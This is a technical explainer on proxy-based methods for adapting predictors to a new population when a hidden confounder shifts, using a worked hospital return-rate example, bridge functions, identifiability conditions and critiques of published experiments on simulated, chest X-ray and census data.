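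Suppose that a third hospital, R, also supplies labelled data, and that half of its patients struggle to pay. Among patients with severe symptoms, 30.9 per cent live in poor districts at hospital P and 60 per cent at hospital R. Their return rates are 0.791 and 0.5. The equations are

- Hospital P: 0.309a + 0.691b = 0.791
- Hospital R: 0.6a + 0.4b = 0.5

For patients with severe symptoms, the bridge's values are again a = 0.1 and b = 1.1. At hospital Q, 76.8 per cent of these patients live in poor districts, so the prediction is 0.768 × 0.1 + 0.232 × 1.1 = 0.332, which is the true rate. The calculation does not use the income groups, their sizes or the proxy's error rates. For patients without severe symptoms, the bridge's values are −0.033 and 0.633, and the prediction is 0.2, which is also the true rate.

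With hospital P alone, we would have one equation with two unknowns. The table shows three solutions and the return rates they imply for patients with severe symptoms.

| Bridge values (poor district, elsewhere) | Hospital P | Hospital R | Hospital Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.791 and 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| 0.618 and 0.868 | 0.791 | 0.718 | 0.676 |
| 0.1 and 1.1 | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.332 |

The constant 0.791 fits hospital P perfectly and predicts no change. The values 0.618 and 0.868 are hospital P's return rates by district, which a model would learn if the hospital added neighbourhood to its inputs. Tsai and colleagues use this solution, P(Y|W,X), to show that one source is not enough. It depends on the probability of each income group given the patient's neighbourhood and symptoms, and that probability changes with the income mix.

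With two groups, the method draws a straight line. At any hospital in the example, the return rate of patients with severe symptoms is 1.1 minus the share of them who live in poor districts. Two hospitals determine the line, and a third can use it to find its return rate from its own share.

Hospital Q lies beyond both sources on this line, which magnifies sampling error. Its predicted return rate is 1.58 times hospital R's rate minus 0.58 times hospital P's. If only 20 per cent of hospital R's patients struggled to pay, the multipliers would be 5.05 and 4.05, so small errors in either rate could make the prediction useless.

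For a categorical U, Tsai and colleagues require at least as many sources, and at least as many proxy categories, as there are groups. The mixes of groups in the sources must also be linearly independent at each value of x. With three income groups, for example, a third hospital whose mix was halfway between those of the other two would add no information.

### Why finitely many sources cannot settle a continuous confounder

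If U is continuous, such as income measured in pounds, each source still adds only one equation at each x. A finite number of equations cannot determine a function that may take a different value at every income.

Tsai and colleagues demonstrate this with cosine waves. U ranges from −π to π, and its density given x is (1 + cos(ru))/2π in source r. Suppose there are k sources and a candidate bridge has error g(u) = cos((k+1)u) at each u. This error averages to zero in every source, because cosine waves of different frequencies are orthogonal over a full cycle, so the candidate fits all k sources perfectly. But in a target where the density is (1 + cos((k+1)u))/2π, the average of g(u) is 1/2, so the prediction is off by 1/2. Adding this target population to the sources would expose that error, but not an error of cos((k+2)u).

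In the published version, Tsai and colleagues conclude that completeness is unlikely to hold in this case. They expect the error to shrink as sources are added if g is smooth enough, but they do not prove how fast. The method that uses concepts avoids the limit because its equations come from the inputs, and a continuous X can supply infinitely many.

Assumptions about the shape of the bridge can make up for missing sources. In the earlier linear example, X = U + v and Y = X + U + e. Suppose there is also a proxy W that equals U plus independent noise. Then m(w,x) = x + w is a bridge, because W averages to U. If the bridge is known to be linear, two sources with different means of U are enough to find it. The same bridge then handles both shifts in U from that example:

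- If the mean of U moves from 0 to 2, W averages 0.5x + 1 among target cases with X = x, so the prediction is 1.5x + 1.
- If the variance of U rises from 1 to 4, W averages 0.8x, so the prediction is 1.8x.

These are the best predictors given earlier.

A simple bridge probably also explains why, in a simulation, Tsai and colleagues could adapt to a continuous U with only two sources. The outcome was Y = (2U − 1)X and the proxy had mean 2U − 1 given U, so wx is a bridge. U followed a Beta(2,4) distribution in one source and Beta(4,2) in the other. A very different function, roughly 2.3w³x, would predict about x in a target where U follows Beta(5,1), when the right answer is 0.67x. Since both functions fit the source data equally well, the method's success must come from a built-in bias toward simpler functions.

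### Estimating the bridge in two stages

In the linear case, ordinary regression is enough. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues first regress W on the other observed variables, then regress Y on the treatment and the predicted value of W. Using the predicted value matters because the recorded proxy is noisy. In the linear example, suppose the noise in W has variance one. Regressing Y on X and W in the original source then gives 1.33x + 0.33w. After the mean of U moves to 2, this formula gives an average outcome of 1.5x + 0.33, only a third of the way from 1.5x to the correct 1.5x + 1.

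For non-linear relations, Tsai and colleagues adopt the two-stage kernel regression of Mastouri and colleagues. A kernel measures how similar two cases are, and kernel regression builds flexible functions from similarities to the training cases. With concepts, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take n₁ source cases with X, C and W, and estimate how the distribution of W depends on x and c.
2. Take n₂ source cases with X, C and Y. Find the h whose average over the distribution from step 1 is closest to the outcomes in squared error, with a penalty on complicated functions.
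3. Use unlabelled target cases to estimate how W and C are jointly distributed given x.
4. For a new target case, average h over the distribution from step 3.

Steps 1 and 2 are the two stages, and steps 3 and 4 apply the bridge to the target. Predicting a new case requires only its inputs x. With several sources, step 1 estimates the distribution of W given x in each source, and step 2 fits one bridge to all the sources. For classification, the method fits a separate bridge for each class and chooses the class with the highest score.

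Most of the computing time goes to inverting two matrices, one with n₁ rows and the other with n₂. The time grows with the cube of the number of rows, so doubling the data makes the inversions take about eight times as long. A direct solution would be far slower because its matrix has n₁ × n₂ rows, or a million for two samples of 1,000. Mastouri and colleagues found an equivalent formula that avoids this matrix. They also propose a one-step alternative, whose running time is also cubic.

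A harder problem is that the bridge equation is often ill-posed, so small errors in the estimated averages can cause large errors in the solution. The penalty in step 2 limits this but adds some bias. In a simulation by Mastouri and colleagues with 1,000 cases, the two-stage method estimated a causal effect with an average error of 0.49. Treating both proxies as if they were the confounder gave an error of 0.61, and ignoring the confounder gave 0.85. But the two-stage method's error was almost the same with 200 cases (0.50), and its standard deviation between runs was 0.29.

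### Simulated data and heart images

Tsai and colleagues first tested the version with concepts on a simulated classification task from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, using 7,000 training cases and the noisiest version of the proxy. As the shift grew, the bridge method's AUROC stayed nearly constant and close to that of a model trained on target labels. AUROC fell for ordinary training, the eigendecomposition and the autoencoder.

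The bridge method had more information, because it used X, W and C from the target while the other adaptation methods used only X. To make the comparison fairer, Tsai and colleagues modified the eigendecomposition to estimate the target's group shares at each x from the target's proxies. They did not give it the target's concepts, and its results did not improve.

The next test used dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes. The inputs were 64-by-64-pixel images of a heart, and the hidden confounder was the heart's rotation. In the source, about four in five rotations were less than half a turn. In the target, rotations were spread evenly between an angle *a* and a full turn, so increasing *a* gave the target a larger share of rotations that were rare in the source. The errors of ordinary training, covariate shift weighting and label shift weighting rose with *a*, while the bridge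 method's error stayed low, nearly matching that of a model trained on target labels.

This is weak evidence that the proxy helps. The outcome was Y = C/4 + sin(U)/20 plus noise, so once C is known, the rotation raises or lowers the average outcome by at most 0.05. The function C/4 is thus almost a bridge without any proxy. The method's advantage probably came mostly from using C in the target, which the competing methods did not do. No exact bridge exists here, because the proxy is a noisy version of cos(U), which is the same for rotations of u and 2π − u, while sin(U) has opposite signs at those two angles.

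The version with several sources lacks this advantage because it uses no concepts. Tsai and colleagues tested it on three variants of the classification task, each with three sources of 3,200 training cases. The table shows the average AUROC over ten runs. "Best alternative" is the highest score among twelve other methods, most of which look for features or predictors that work in every source.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
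|---|---|---|---|
| Share with U=0 in the sources | 10%, 20% and 30% | 40%, 50% and 60% | 70%, 80% and 90% |
| Share with U=0 in the target | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Ordinary training on pooled sources | 0.803 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
| Best alternative | 0.807 | 0.916 | 0.849 |
| Bridge method | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.857 |
| Training on labelled target data | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.888 |

The bridge method closed 59 per cent of the gap between pooled training and training on target labels in task 1, 77 per cent in task 2 and 22 per cent in task 3. The improvement in task 3 was no larger than the standard deviation between runs. In task 1, IRM scored 0.799 and a version of REx scored 0.801, slightly below pooled training. An older adaptation method, which assumes that the target distribution of X given Y is a mixture of the source distributions, scored 0.522, barely better than guessing.

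### Chest X-rays

The only test on real data used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The task was to predict from an image whether the report was labelled "No Finding", meaning that it mentions no abnormality. The concept C was an embedding of the report (a list of numbers that summarises its text), and the proxy W was the patient's age.

Tsai and colleagues created the shift by resampling the data, so the experiment cannot show whether this kind of shift occurs between real hospitals. In the source, 10 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men had no finding. Across the targets, the share rose to 90 per cent for women and fell to 10 per cent for men, while each sex always made up half of the patients.

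With concepts and 1,000 training cases, adaptation recovered much of the accuracy of models trained on target data. Multi-source adaptation used two sources with 250 training cases each, and the share of women with no finding was 10 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. It did slightly better than logistic regression on the pooled sources, but no better than a kernel model that used only source data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the sources may have been too few or too similar, given the small samples. This is plausible, since sources with shares of 0.1 and 0.2 multiplied errors by four to five in the hospital example.

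The choice of concept and proxy may matter even more. The "No Finding" label comes from the report's text, and the concept C is an embedding of the same report. Target data that include C therefore nearly contain the outcome, which would make adaptation easy even with a useless proxy.

Without concepts, the method had to rely on age, which may carry no information about U. In this experiment, U=1 for women without findings and men with findings, in equal numbers, and U=0 for everyone else, so half of the patients in each group have findings. Tsai and colleagues chose age because they expected it to correlate with findings. If that correlation is the same for women and men, age has the same distribution in both U groups, and no bridge exists.

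### What the target must record

The bridge methods drop several requirements of the eigendecomposition but need more data from the target.

| | Eigendecomposition | Bridge with concepts | Bridge with several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sources | One | One | At least as many as there are groups |
| Source variables | X, C, W, Y | X, C, W, Y | X, W, Y |
| Unlabelled target variables | X | X, C, W | X, W |
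| Hidden confounder | Categorical, with a known number of groups | Any type | Categorical |
| Direct effect of W on Y | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The target's W and C must come from the same patients, because the formula uses their joint distribution given x. If concepts require a physician's time, recording them may be almost as hard for hospital Q as recording outcomes. A proxy such as region is usually easier to record, so the version with several sources is preferable when enough hospitals will share labelled data. If hospital Q can provide only X, neither bridge formula applies, and the eigendecomposition is the only one of these three methods it can use.

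## Is a single proxy enough?

The proxy methods described so far all need either a concept or several labelled sources, and many hospitals would have neither. Prashant and colleagues propose a method for this case that uses one labelled source and one proxy, but they assume that the hidden group can be inferred almost with certainty from some inputs.

### What one proxy leaves open

If X, W and Y are binary and there is no concept, hospital P's records give only 7 free numbers for 9 unknowns, as counted earlier. Knowing the proxy's two error rates would reduce the unknowns to 7.

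Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, showed how. Let δ be the share of patients in poor districts among those who do not struggle to pay, and ε the share living elsewhere among those who do. Then

P(x, y, U=1) = [P(x, y, W=1) − δ · P(x, y)] / (1 − ε − δ)

An analyst who knows δ and ε, for example from a survey of some of the patients, can rebuild the joint distribution of X, Y and U. Otherwise, the only restriction on δ and ε is that the formula must give valid probabilities. Hospital P's records then fit any δ up to 0.204 and any ε up to 0.435. The table compares the original example with one alternative that produces the same records.

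| | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Share in poor districts, patients who struggle to pay | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share in poor districts, other patients | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of source patients who struggle to pay | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Return rate with severe symptoms, patients who struggle to pay | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Return rate with severe symptoms, other patients | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| P(Y=1\|do(X=1)) at hospital P | 0.84 | 0.874 |
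| Correct prediction at hospital Q with severe symptoms | 0.332 | 0.332 |

The target prediction is the same even though the groups and the causal effect differ. This is because any population in this example is a mixture of the same two groups, so its joint distribution of symptoms and returns lies on a straight line between theirs. Hospital P's patients in poor districts and its other patients give two points on that line. In poor districts, 52.3 per cent have severe symptoms and 32.3 per cent both have severe symptoms and return. Elsewhere, the figures are 41.1 and 35.7 per cent. Each additional percentage point of patients with severe symptoms thus lowers the share who have severe symptoms and return by 0.3 points. At hospital Q, where 76 per cent have severe symptoms, that share must be 25.2 per cent, so the return rate among patients with severe symptoms is 25.2/76, or 0.332.

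The same argument works with more groups, provided that the groups' distributions of W are linearly independent and so are their distributions of X. It requires unlabelled inputs from the target and a proxy with no direct effect on the outcome. If the proxy does have a direct effect, the target prediction is no longer identified. For example, suppose that return depends only on symptoms and district, and that patients with severe symptoms return at a rate of 0.618 in poor districts and 0.868 elsewhere. Hospital P's records and hospital Q's inputs would look the same as before, but the right prediction at hospital Q would be 0.676.

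One proxy and one source are therefore not enough in general. We cannot recover the groups from them even when the proxy is clean, so a method that predicts through the groups needs something more. Miao and colleagues note that recovering the groups normally takes three independent proxies.

Other single-proxy methods add different information. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses several labelled sources to find the causal effect in a target that records only W. In the hospital example, the bridge from hospitals P and R is 0.1 for poor districts and 1.1 for other districts, and 74 per cent of hospital Q's patients live in poor districts. The effect is therefore 0.74 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 1.1 = 0.36, which is the correct do-probability. *Kernel Single Proxy Control for Deterministic Confounding* (Xu and Gretton, 2023) instead assumes that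 X and U determine the outcome exactly.

### Inputs that give a group away

Prashant and colleagues assume that each group has at least one input at which it is very likely. Formally, there is a number η between 1/2 and 1 such that, for every group u,

maxₓ P(U=u|X=x) ≥ η

They also require W to be independent of X and Y given U, and the groups' proxy distributions to be linearly independent.

Suppose there are three income groups and three regions. We can draw any distribution over the regions as a point in a triangle, where each corner means that everyone lives in one region. Each income group's distribution is one point, and the three points form a smaller triangle inside the first. Patients with inputs x are a mixture of the groups, so their distribution over regions, P(W|X=x), is a point in the smaller triangle.

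The analyst sees only the cloud of points for different inputs and has to infer the smaller triangle from it. If each group has some input at which membership in that group is certain, the cloud reaches all three corners, which are its outermost points. If the cloud stops short of the corners, many triangles fit around it.

The idea has a precedent in topic modelling, which uses "anchor words" that occur in only one topic to help sort documents by subject. Roberts, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift*, applied it to hidden classes whose shares differ between populations. Unlabelled data determine the classes, except for their names, if there are at least as many populations as classes, the shares differ enough, and each class has a region of inputs unique to it.

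When η is below one, the corners are only approximately known. Prashant and colleagues compare two models that both satisfy the assumptions and reproduce the same distribution of X and W. After matching up the group names, they prove that the two models' values of P(U=u|X=x) differ at every x by at most an amount of order

(1 − η)/(2η − 1)

The expression is 0.01 for η = 0.99, 0.125 for η = 0.9 and 0.5 for η = 0.75. The proof shows that a matrix converts one model's group probabilities into the other's. Because each group has a probability near 1 somewhere, most matrix entries that differ much from 0 or 1 would produce a probability below 0 or above 1. The matrix must therefore be close to one that only reorders the groups.

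The hospital example does not satisfy the assumption, because even patients with severe symptoms have only a 0.182 chance of struggling to pay at hospital P. The share of patients from poor districts is 0.309 among those with severe symptoms and 0.221 among those without. These are the two observed points, but the true end points are 0.8 and 0.2. An analyst who assumed η = 1 would mistake the observed points for the end points. The inferred groups would then be the patients with and without severe symptoms, and reweighting them would leave the prediction at 0.791.

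### From the groups to a prediction

The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network, the encoder, that turns inputs x into a probability for each group. Train it together with a decoder, which is a table of each group's proxy distribution, so that the two predict W from X.
2. Add a penalty on the decoder row with the largest variance, meaning the row furthest from equal probabilities for all proxy categories. This favours a smaller triangle around the cloud.
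3. Train one predictor of Y, called an expert, for each group. The experts share all their layers except the last, and the encoder's probabilities determine how much each expert contributes.
4. In the target, estimate the change in the group shares from unlabelled inputs, using the moment equations described earlier. Reweight the group probabilities and combine the experts again.

The target data do not need to include W and are not used in training, but step 4 needs a batch of target inputs because one patient is not enough to show how the mix of groups has changed. Prashant and colleagues choose the number of groups by starting at one and adding more until predictions of W on held-out data stop improving.

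A second version replaces the proxy with the source each patient comes from, so the encoder and decoder predict the source from X. Only one source needs labels, so a health centre with outcome data could use unlabelled records from other centres to learn about the groups. Every group in the target must still occur in the labelled source.

Two steps have weaker support than the theorem might suggest. The first is the penalty. Prashant and colleagues state that, when η = 1, the true decoder has a strictly lower penalty than any other that fits, but their proof shows only that no other has a lower one. Ties can occur. For example, if the true shares in poor districts are 0.2 and 0.7, a decoder with shares of 0.2 and 0.8 can fit the same data and has the same penalty, because in both cases 0.2 is at least as far from one half as the other share.

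The second is the training of the experts, which the theorem does not cover. Even if the encoder is perfect, ordinary training on X and Y gives only one equation at each x. For patients with severe symptoms at hospital P, the equation is 0.182a + 0.818b = 0.791, where a and b are the groups' return rates. The true rates, 0.3 and 0.9, satisfy it, but so do the pairs 0.791 and 0.791, and 1 and 0.744. At hospital Q, these three pairs would give predictions of 0.332, 0.791 and 0.987, respectively.

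The data determine an expert only at inputs that almost certainly belong to its group. Elsewhere, the expert's output depends on how the network extrapolates. The proxy W could supply the missing equations, as it does in the eigendecomposition, but step 3 of the method does not use it.

### Results on simulated and census data

The simulated task has three groups, whose shares change from 15, 35 and 50 per cent in the source to 70, 20 and 10 per cent in the target. X consists of three measurements, and the proxy has three categories. The multi-source version has three source populations with different group shares and the same target. The table gives accuracy in the target, averaged over five runs.

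| Method | One proxy | Several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.484 | 0.466 |
| REx, the best alternative | 0.523 | 0.490 |
| Bridge method, with noise for the missing variable | 0.485 | 0.462 |
| New method without the penalty | 0.870 | 0.794 |
| New method | 0.896 | 0.811 |

A model trained on the source in the ordinary way does worse than a coin toss on the target because the relation between inputs and outcome reverses. The coefficient of the second measurement is 2.7 in the first group, −4.8 in the second and −10.8 in the third. The source consists mostly of the last two groups, and the target mostly of the first. Most of the improvement occurs even without the penalty.

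The simulation also suggests that the method can tolerate some uncertainty about the groups. If the stated noise level of 0.2 is a variance, the middle group's probability never exceeds about 0.80, and the error bound is of little use at that level.

The result for several sources is harder to interpret because Prashant and colleagues do not specify which source had labels. Only one of the three sources contains all the groups, and its shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent are close to the target's. If that source supplied the labels, ordinary training on it should have worked well, whereas labelled data from either of the others would have lacked a group that occurs in the target.

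They also used five prediction tasks from US census data and created the shifts by resampling. In the first three tasks below, one group's share rises from 5 per cent in the source to 95 per cent in the target. In the last two, the sources are mostly Californian and the target is 90 per cent Puerto Rican.

| Outcome | Hidden confounder | Proxy | Ordinary training | Best other method | New method |
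|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Public insurance and independent living | 0.670 | 0.702 | 0.709 |
| Public health insurance | Age above or below the mean | Simulated, right 80% of the time | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | New York or California | Simulated, right 95% of the time | 0.552 | 0.562 | 0.658 |
| Income | State | Which source | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
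| Same address a year ago | State | Which source | 0.755 | None higher | 0.758 |

The new method had the highest average accuracy in all five tasks, but its lead in the address task was smaller than the standard deviation across runs (0.008). The two simulated proxies satisfy the independence condition by construction. The only real proxy is in the employment task, where the condition is doubtful because losing a job can make someone eligible for public insurance.

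IRM, REx and a third method had the advantage of receiving the true groups during training, although they still had to find one predictor for all populations. The bridge method needs both a proxy and source labels, but Prashant and colleagues replaced whichever was missing with random noise, so the method's conditions could not hold. On the census tasks, it also received only 5,000 training cases because of its memory needs, while the employment dataset has 170,000. These results therefore do not show which method is better when both a proxy and source labels are available.

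Rahiminasab and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that violates its main assumption, because X is independent of the continuous confounder U. At four of the five shift levels, the method had the highest error of the five they compared. At the largest shift, its mean squared error was 0.473, compared with 0.411 for the bridge method and 0.279 for ordinary training that included a few labelled target cases. The samples were very small, with 35 initial cases per source, but more data would not have solved the problem, because target inputs that are independent of U carry no information about how U's distribution has changed.

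### Do more inputs make the assumption realistic?

Prashant and colleagues argue that we should expect near-certain inputs when X has many dimensions. They build on D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), who warn in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that recording more variables makes it harder to find comparable people in the treated and untreated groups. The same effect is useful here because it makes hidden groups easier to tell apart. If every added variable contributes at least a fixed amount of new information about U, certainty about group membership can get arbitrarily close to one as variables are added. But real records often contain redundant variables, and a hundred measurements of blood chemistry may provide little information about income.

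If X nearly determines U for almost everyone, the relation between X and Y barely shifts, as with the harmless shifts described earlier. The method would recover the groups accurately but have little to correct.

To see where it could help, suppose hospital P records several symptoms, each of which occurs in 80 per cent of patients who struggle to pay and 40 per cent of the others. The symptoms are independent within each group. The share of patients who struggle to pay is again 0.1 at hospital P and 0.9 at hospital Q. The last column shows the average change, over hospital Q's patients, in the probability of struggling to pay given the symptoms.

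| Number of symptoms | Highest chance of struggling to pay at hospital P | Average change between hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 20 | Above 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 40 | Above 0.999 | 0.01 |

The method assumes that some patients' symptoms make their group nearly certain. This assumption fails with only one symptom, even though the shift is large. With forty symptoms it holds, but an unadapted predictor is already nearly right. An intermediate number, such as ten, satisfies the assumption and still leaves errors to correct. About 1 in 90 patients at hospital P has all ten symptoms, and those patients show what the smaller group is like. For most other patients, the group remains uncertain enough for the shift to matter.

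The number of inputs alone does not show whether a dataset falls in this range. Prashant and colleagues do not estimate η for the census tasks, where the inputs include education, occupation and marital status. The fitted encoder's output is not reliable evidence either. Because the penalty favours a tight fit around the observed points, the encoder can assign groups with near certainty even when the inputs carry little information about U.

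## What if the proxy is too crude or too noisy?

A proxy can be related to the hidden confounder U but carry too little information about it. A noisy proxy has a slightly different distribution for each value of U, so estimates are unstable unless the samples are very large. A crude proxy has the same distribution for two or more values of U, so those values can't be distinguished even with unlimited data. Neighbourhood is a noisy proxy for money troubles if rich and poor patients often live side by side. It is crude if patients with small debts and patients with large debts are spread across neighbourhoods in the same way.

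### How a bridge amplifies noise

In the hospital example, 80 per cent of low-income patients and 20 per cent of high-income patients live in poor districts. The bridge then predicts a return rate of 1.1 − q for patients with severe symptoms, where q is the share of those patients who live in poor districts.

Now suppose that the two shares are 55 and 45 per cent. The bridge must still average 0.3 in one group and 0.9 in the other:

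- 0.55a + 0.45b = 0.3
- 0.45a + 0.55b = 0.9

The solution is a = −2.4 and b = 3.6, so the prediction is 3.6 − 6q. With exact data, q is 0.545 at hospital Q and the prediction is still 0.332, the true rate. But an error of 0.05 in q, which is typical with 100 target patients who have severe symptoms, now moves the prediction by 0.30 instead of 0.05. Reducing the prediction's standard error to 0.05 would take about 3,600 such patients, even if the bridge were known exactly.

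Errors in the source data grow in the same way. With the noisy proxy, 46.8 per cent of patients with severe symptoms live in poor districts at hospital P and 51.7 per cent at hospital R, so the method draws a line through two points that almost coincide. If sampling error lowered hospital R's figure by two percentage points, the prediction for hospital Q would fall from 0.332 to 0.01. With the clearer proxy, the same error would lower it only to 0.30.

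Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues describe the bridge equation as an inverse problem, in which the analyst recovers a function from its averages. A noisy proxy makes these averages nearly equal across groups, so recovering the function magnifies chance differences between them along with the real ones.

### What regularisation costs

The usual remedy is regularisation, such as the ridge penalty in the two-stage kernel method, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the fitting error. The table applies this penalty to the hospital example with exact data from hospitals P and R, so any error in the prediction comes from the penalty alone.

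| Share in poor districts (struggle to pay, others) | Penalty λ | Bridge values | Prediction at hospital Q | Effect of a 0.05 error in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 and 1.10 | 0.332 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.15 and 1.05 | 0.355 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 | −2.40 and 3.60 | 0.332 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.05 and 1.21 | 0.579 | 0.06 |

The penalty makes the noisy proxy almost as stable as the clear one, but it also makes the prediction badly wrong. As the penalty grows, the two bridge values move closer together and the prediction depends less on the proxy, so the method comes closer to not adapting at all. Tsai and colleagues choose their tuning parameters by cross-validation, which offers limited protection against this bias because an unlabelled target has no outcomes on which to measure it.

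Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, give a general bound for causal effects. They measure the strength of the proxies by κ, the smallest singular value of the matrix in the bridge equations, which shows how close that matrix is to having no inverse. In the hospital example, the matrix has one row of proxy frequencies per source, and κ is 0.29 for the clear proxy and 0.05 for the noisy one. With n cases, d coefficients and a bridge of size M, the error in the estimated bridge is at most of the order of

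(1 + M)/√(κ² + λ) · √(d/n) + λM/(κ² + λ)

plus whatever error comes from approximating the bridge with d coefficients. The first term is sampling noise, which a small κ amplifies and a larger λ reduces. The second is the bias from the penalty. It is small when λ is far below κ², but with a weak proxy even a modest λ exceeds κ². In the last row of the table, κ² is 0.002 and λ is 0.01, and only about a fifth of the difference between the bridge values survives.

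More data help because they allow a smaller penalty. Wang and colleagues also reduce the damage by adding a second bridge, which reweights patients using the other proxy. The bias of the combined estimate depends on the product of the two bridges' errors. Multiplying the separate error bounds counts the factor 1/κ twice, but Wang and colleagues prove that it enters only once. In their numerical example, the true bias was 11.00, the older bound was 571.75 and the new bound was 20.97. The adaptation method of Tsai and colleagues uses a single bridge, so it lacks this protection.

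Simulations for an HIV prevention trial show how unstable bridge estimates can be. In *Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how many participants would have caught HIV on a placebo. The trial had no placebo group, so they borrowed one from another trial and used region and earlier sexually transmitted infections as proxies for the local risk of infection. In simulations with 6,500 participants and moderately informative proxies, about 12 per cent of the bridge estimates were impossible, with an incidence below 0 or above 100 per cent. Strengthening the proxy that stood for region cut this to about 1 per cent. Estimates from a regression that assumed a particular form for the risk varied less than the bridge estimates, so additional assumptions can replace some of the missing information.

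Song and colleagues also simulated a proxy with no relation to U. The true chance of staying free of HIV for a year was 0.959. With a weak second proxy, the median estimate was 0.977, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.249 with 10,000 records and 0.284 with a million. Song and colleagues warn that analysts who don't check the strength of their proxies may trust estimates that look precise but are biased. In simulations from *Proximal Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Studies* (2021), estimates stayed nearly unbiased when the proxies fell slightly short of the required relevance to U, but larger shortfalls increased the bias and made the confidence intervals unreliable.

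### Hidden values that a proxy cannot tell apart

A proxy can also be informative about some differences in U but not others. Suppose that some of the patients who struggle to pay have a car and others do not. A car makes it easier to return for treatment but has no bearing on their symptoms or where they live.

| Hidden group | Chance of severe symptoms | Chance of living in a poor district | Chance of return with severe symptoms |
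|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles to pay, has a car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Struggles to pay, no car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Does not struggle | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A proxy that is too crude breaks completeness, the condition that the proxies reflect every difference between values of U. Adding proxies may help, but only if they capture the missing difference, because missing a single component of U is enough to break completeness. *ProximalFM* (2026) measures how much each proxy adds to the prediction of each component. Proxies with more dimensions were slightly more informative on average (a correlation of 0.17), but the number of dimensions had almost no correlation with how well a proxy captured the component it captured worst (0.03 for one proxy and 0.02 for the other).

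*Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (2022) shows that, in linear models, adjusting with such proxies can make the estimate of a causal effect arbitrarily more biased than not adjusting at all. Adjustment is guaranteed to reduce bias if the confounder makes the two proxies rise and fall together and the proxies meet a separate relevance condition. The paper therefore tentatively suggests choosing proxies that are positively associated.

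Rahiminasab and colleagues ask what a predictor can still achieve when the proxy is crude. They group together all values of U that give the proxy the same distribution, and call the groups latent equivalent classes. The example has three hidden groups but only two classes: patients who struggle to pay and patients who do not. The proxy's distribution in any population r is a mixture over the K classes:

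P_r(W|x) = Σⱼ πⱼ(x,r) · P(W | class j)

Here πⱼ(x,r) is the probability that a patient with inputs x in population r belongs to class j. For each x, these probabilities form a matrix with one row per source and one column per class. The main condition is that this matrix has rank K, which requires at least as many sources as classes and sufficiently different class mixes. Among patients with severe symptoms, the mixes are 0.182 and 0.818 at hospital P and 0.667 and 0.333 at hospital R, so the rank is 2, as required.

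This cross-population rank condition is weaker than completeness because it ignores differences within a class. If, at every hospital, half of the patients who struggle to pay have a car, then a function that is 1 for that half, −1 for the other half and 0 for all other patients averages to zero at every hospital. Completeness therefore fails, but the rank condition can still hold.

Two further conditions ensure that a bridge exists. The classes' proxy distributions must be linearly independent, and there must be one number per class that reproduces every source's average outcome when weighted by the class probabilities. Rahiminasab and colleagues call the second condition compatibility. Their theorem then states that the target prediction is unique even though the bridge may not be:

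1. If two bridges both fit every source, the difference between them averages to zero in every source.
2. By the rank condition, the difference must also average to zero within each class.
3. The target is a mixture of the same classes, so the difference averages to zero there too, and both bridges give the same prediction.

Similar results exist for causal effects. *Inference on Strongly Identified Functionals of Weakly Identified Functions* (2022) considers models in which the treatment adds a fixed amount to the outcome. That amount is the same in every bridge of the corresponding form, even when the rest of the bridge is not unique. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) replaces completeness with a condition that is specific to the outcome. This condition can hold when completeness fails, but the paper's method fails in some cases that the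 usual method can handle.

### A unique prediction can still be wrong

Suppose that at hospitals P and R, half of the patients who struggle to pay have a car. The average return rate for patients who struggle to pay and have severe symptoms is then 0.3, as in the original example. The bridge is therefore unchanged, and the unique prediction for hospital Q is again 0.332.

That prediction is correct if half of hospital Q's patients who struggle to pay also have a car. If none of them have a car, the true return rate is 0.947 × 0.1 + 0.053 × 0.9 = 0.142. If all of them have one, it is 0.521. The distributions of X and W at hospital Q are the same in all three cases, because having a car affects neither a patient's symptoms nor their district.

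The latent shift assumption does not rule this out, since it allows any change in the mix of U. The formal compatibility condition, which Rahiminasab and colleagues state only for the sources, does not rule it out either. With two sources and two classes of full rank, any pair of return rates satisfies that condition. The proof shows that all bridges agree on the target, but it assumes that a bridge from the sources is also a bridge in the target. The prediction is right only if each class has the same average outcome at a given x in the target as in the sources. That holds if the members of a class do not differ in their outcomes, or if the shift leaves the mix within each class unchanged.

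Rahiminasab and colleagues come close to stating this requirement in their commentary. They explain compatibility as the proxy's ability to distinguish the differences in U that matter for the outcome, and they list its violation among the cases where their method fails. But they describe the violation as one in which no bridge exists. In the car example, a bridge exists and fits both sources perfectly, so an analyst could not detect the problem from the fit. *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls* proves a similar result for causal effects, which may not be identified even when the observed equations have solutions for both kinds of bridge.

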